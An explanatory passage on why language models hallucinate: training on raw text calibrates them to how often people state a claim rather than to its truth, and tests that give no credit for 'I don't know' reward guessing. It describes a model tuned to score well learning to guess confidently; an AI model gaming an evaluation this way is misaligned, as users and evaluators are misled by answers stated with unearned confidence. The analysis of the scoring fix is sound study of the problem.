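Training on raw text rewards a model for predicting what people write. If 70% of the texts that address a question repeat a myth, the model that predicts text best will give the myth a probability of 70%. That probability is well calibrated as a prediction of what a text will say, but not as an estimate of whether the myth is true. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that hallucination and several other failures are all forms of miscalibration, which it defines as a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. One of its examples is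 a model that confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry". By that definition, a learned misconception is a calibration error, and a model could make many such errors while having excellent perplexity on web text.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after further training because of the way people test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points more on average than "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well will learn to guess. They propose changing how existing tests are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

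If a wrong answer were scored as −1, for example, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. A model that followed this rule would stop naming dates at random, but it would still state the answers that it gave a probability of 90%, including the one in ten that are false.
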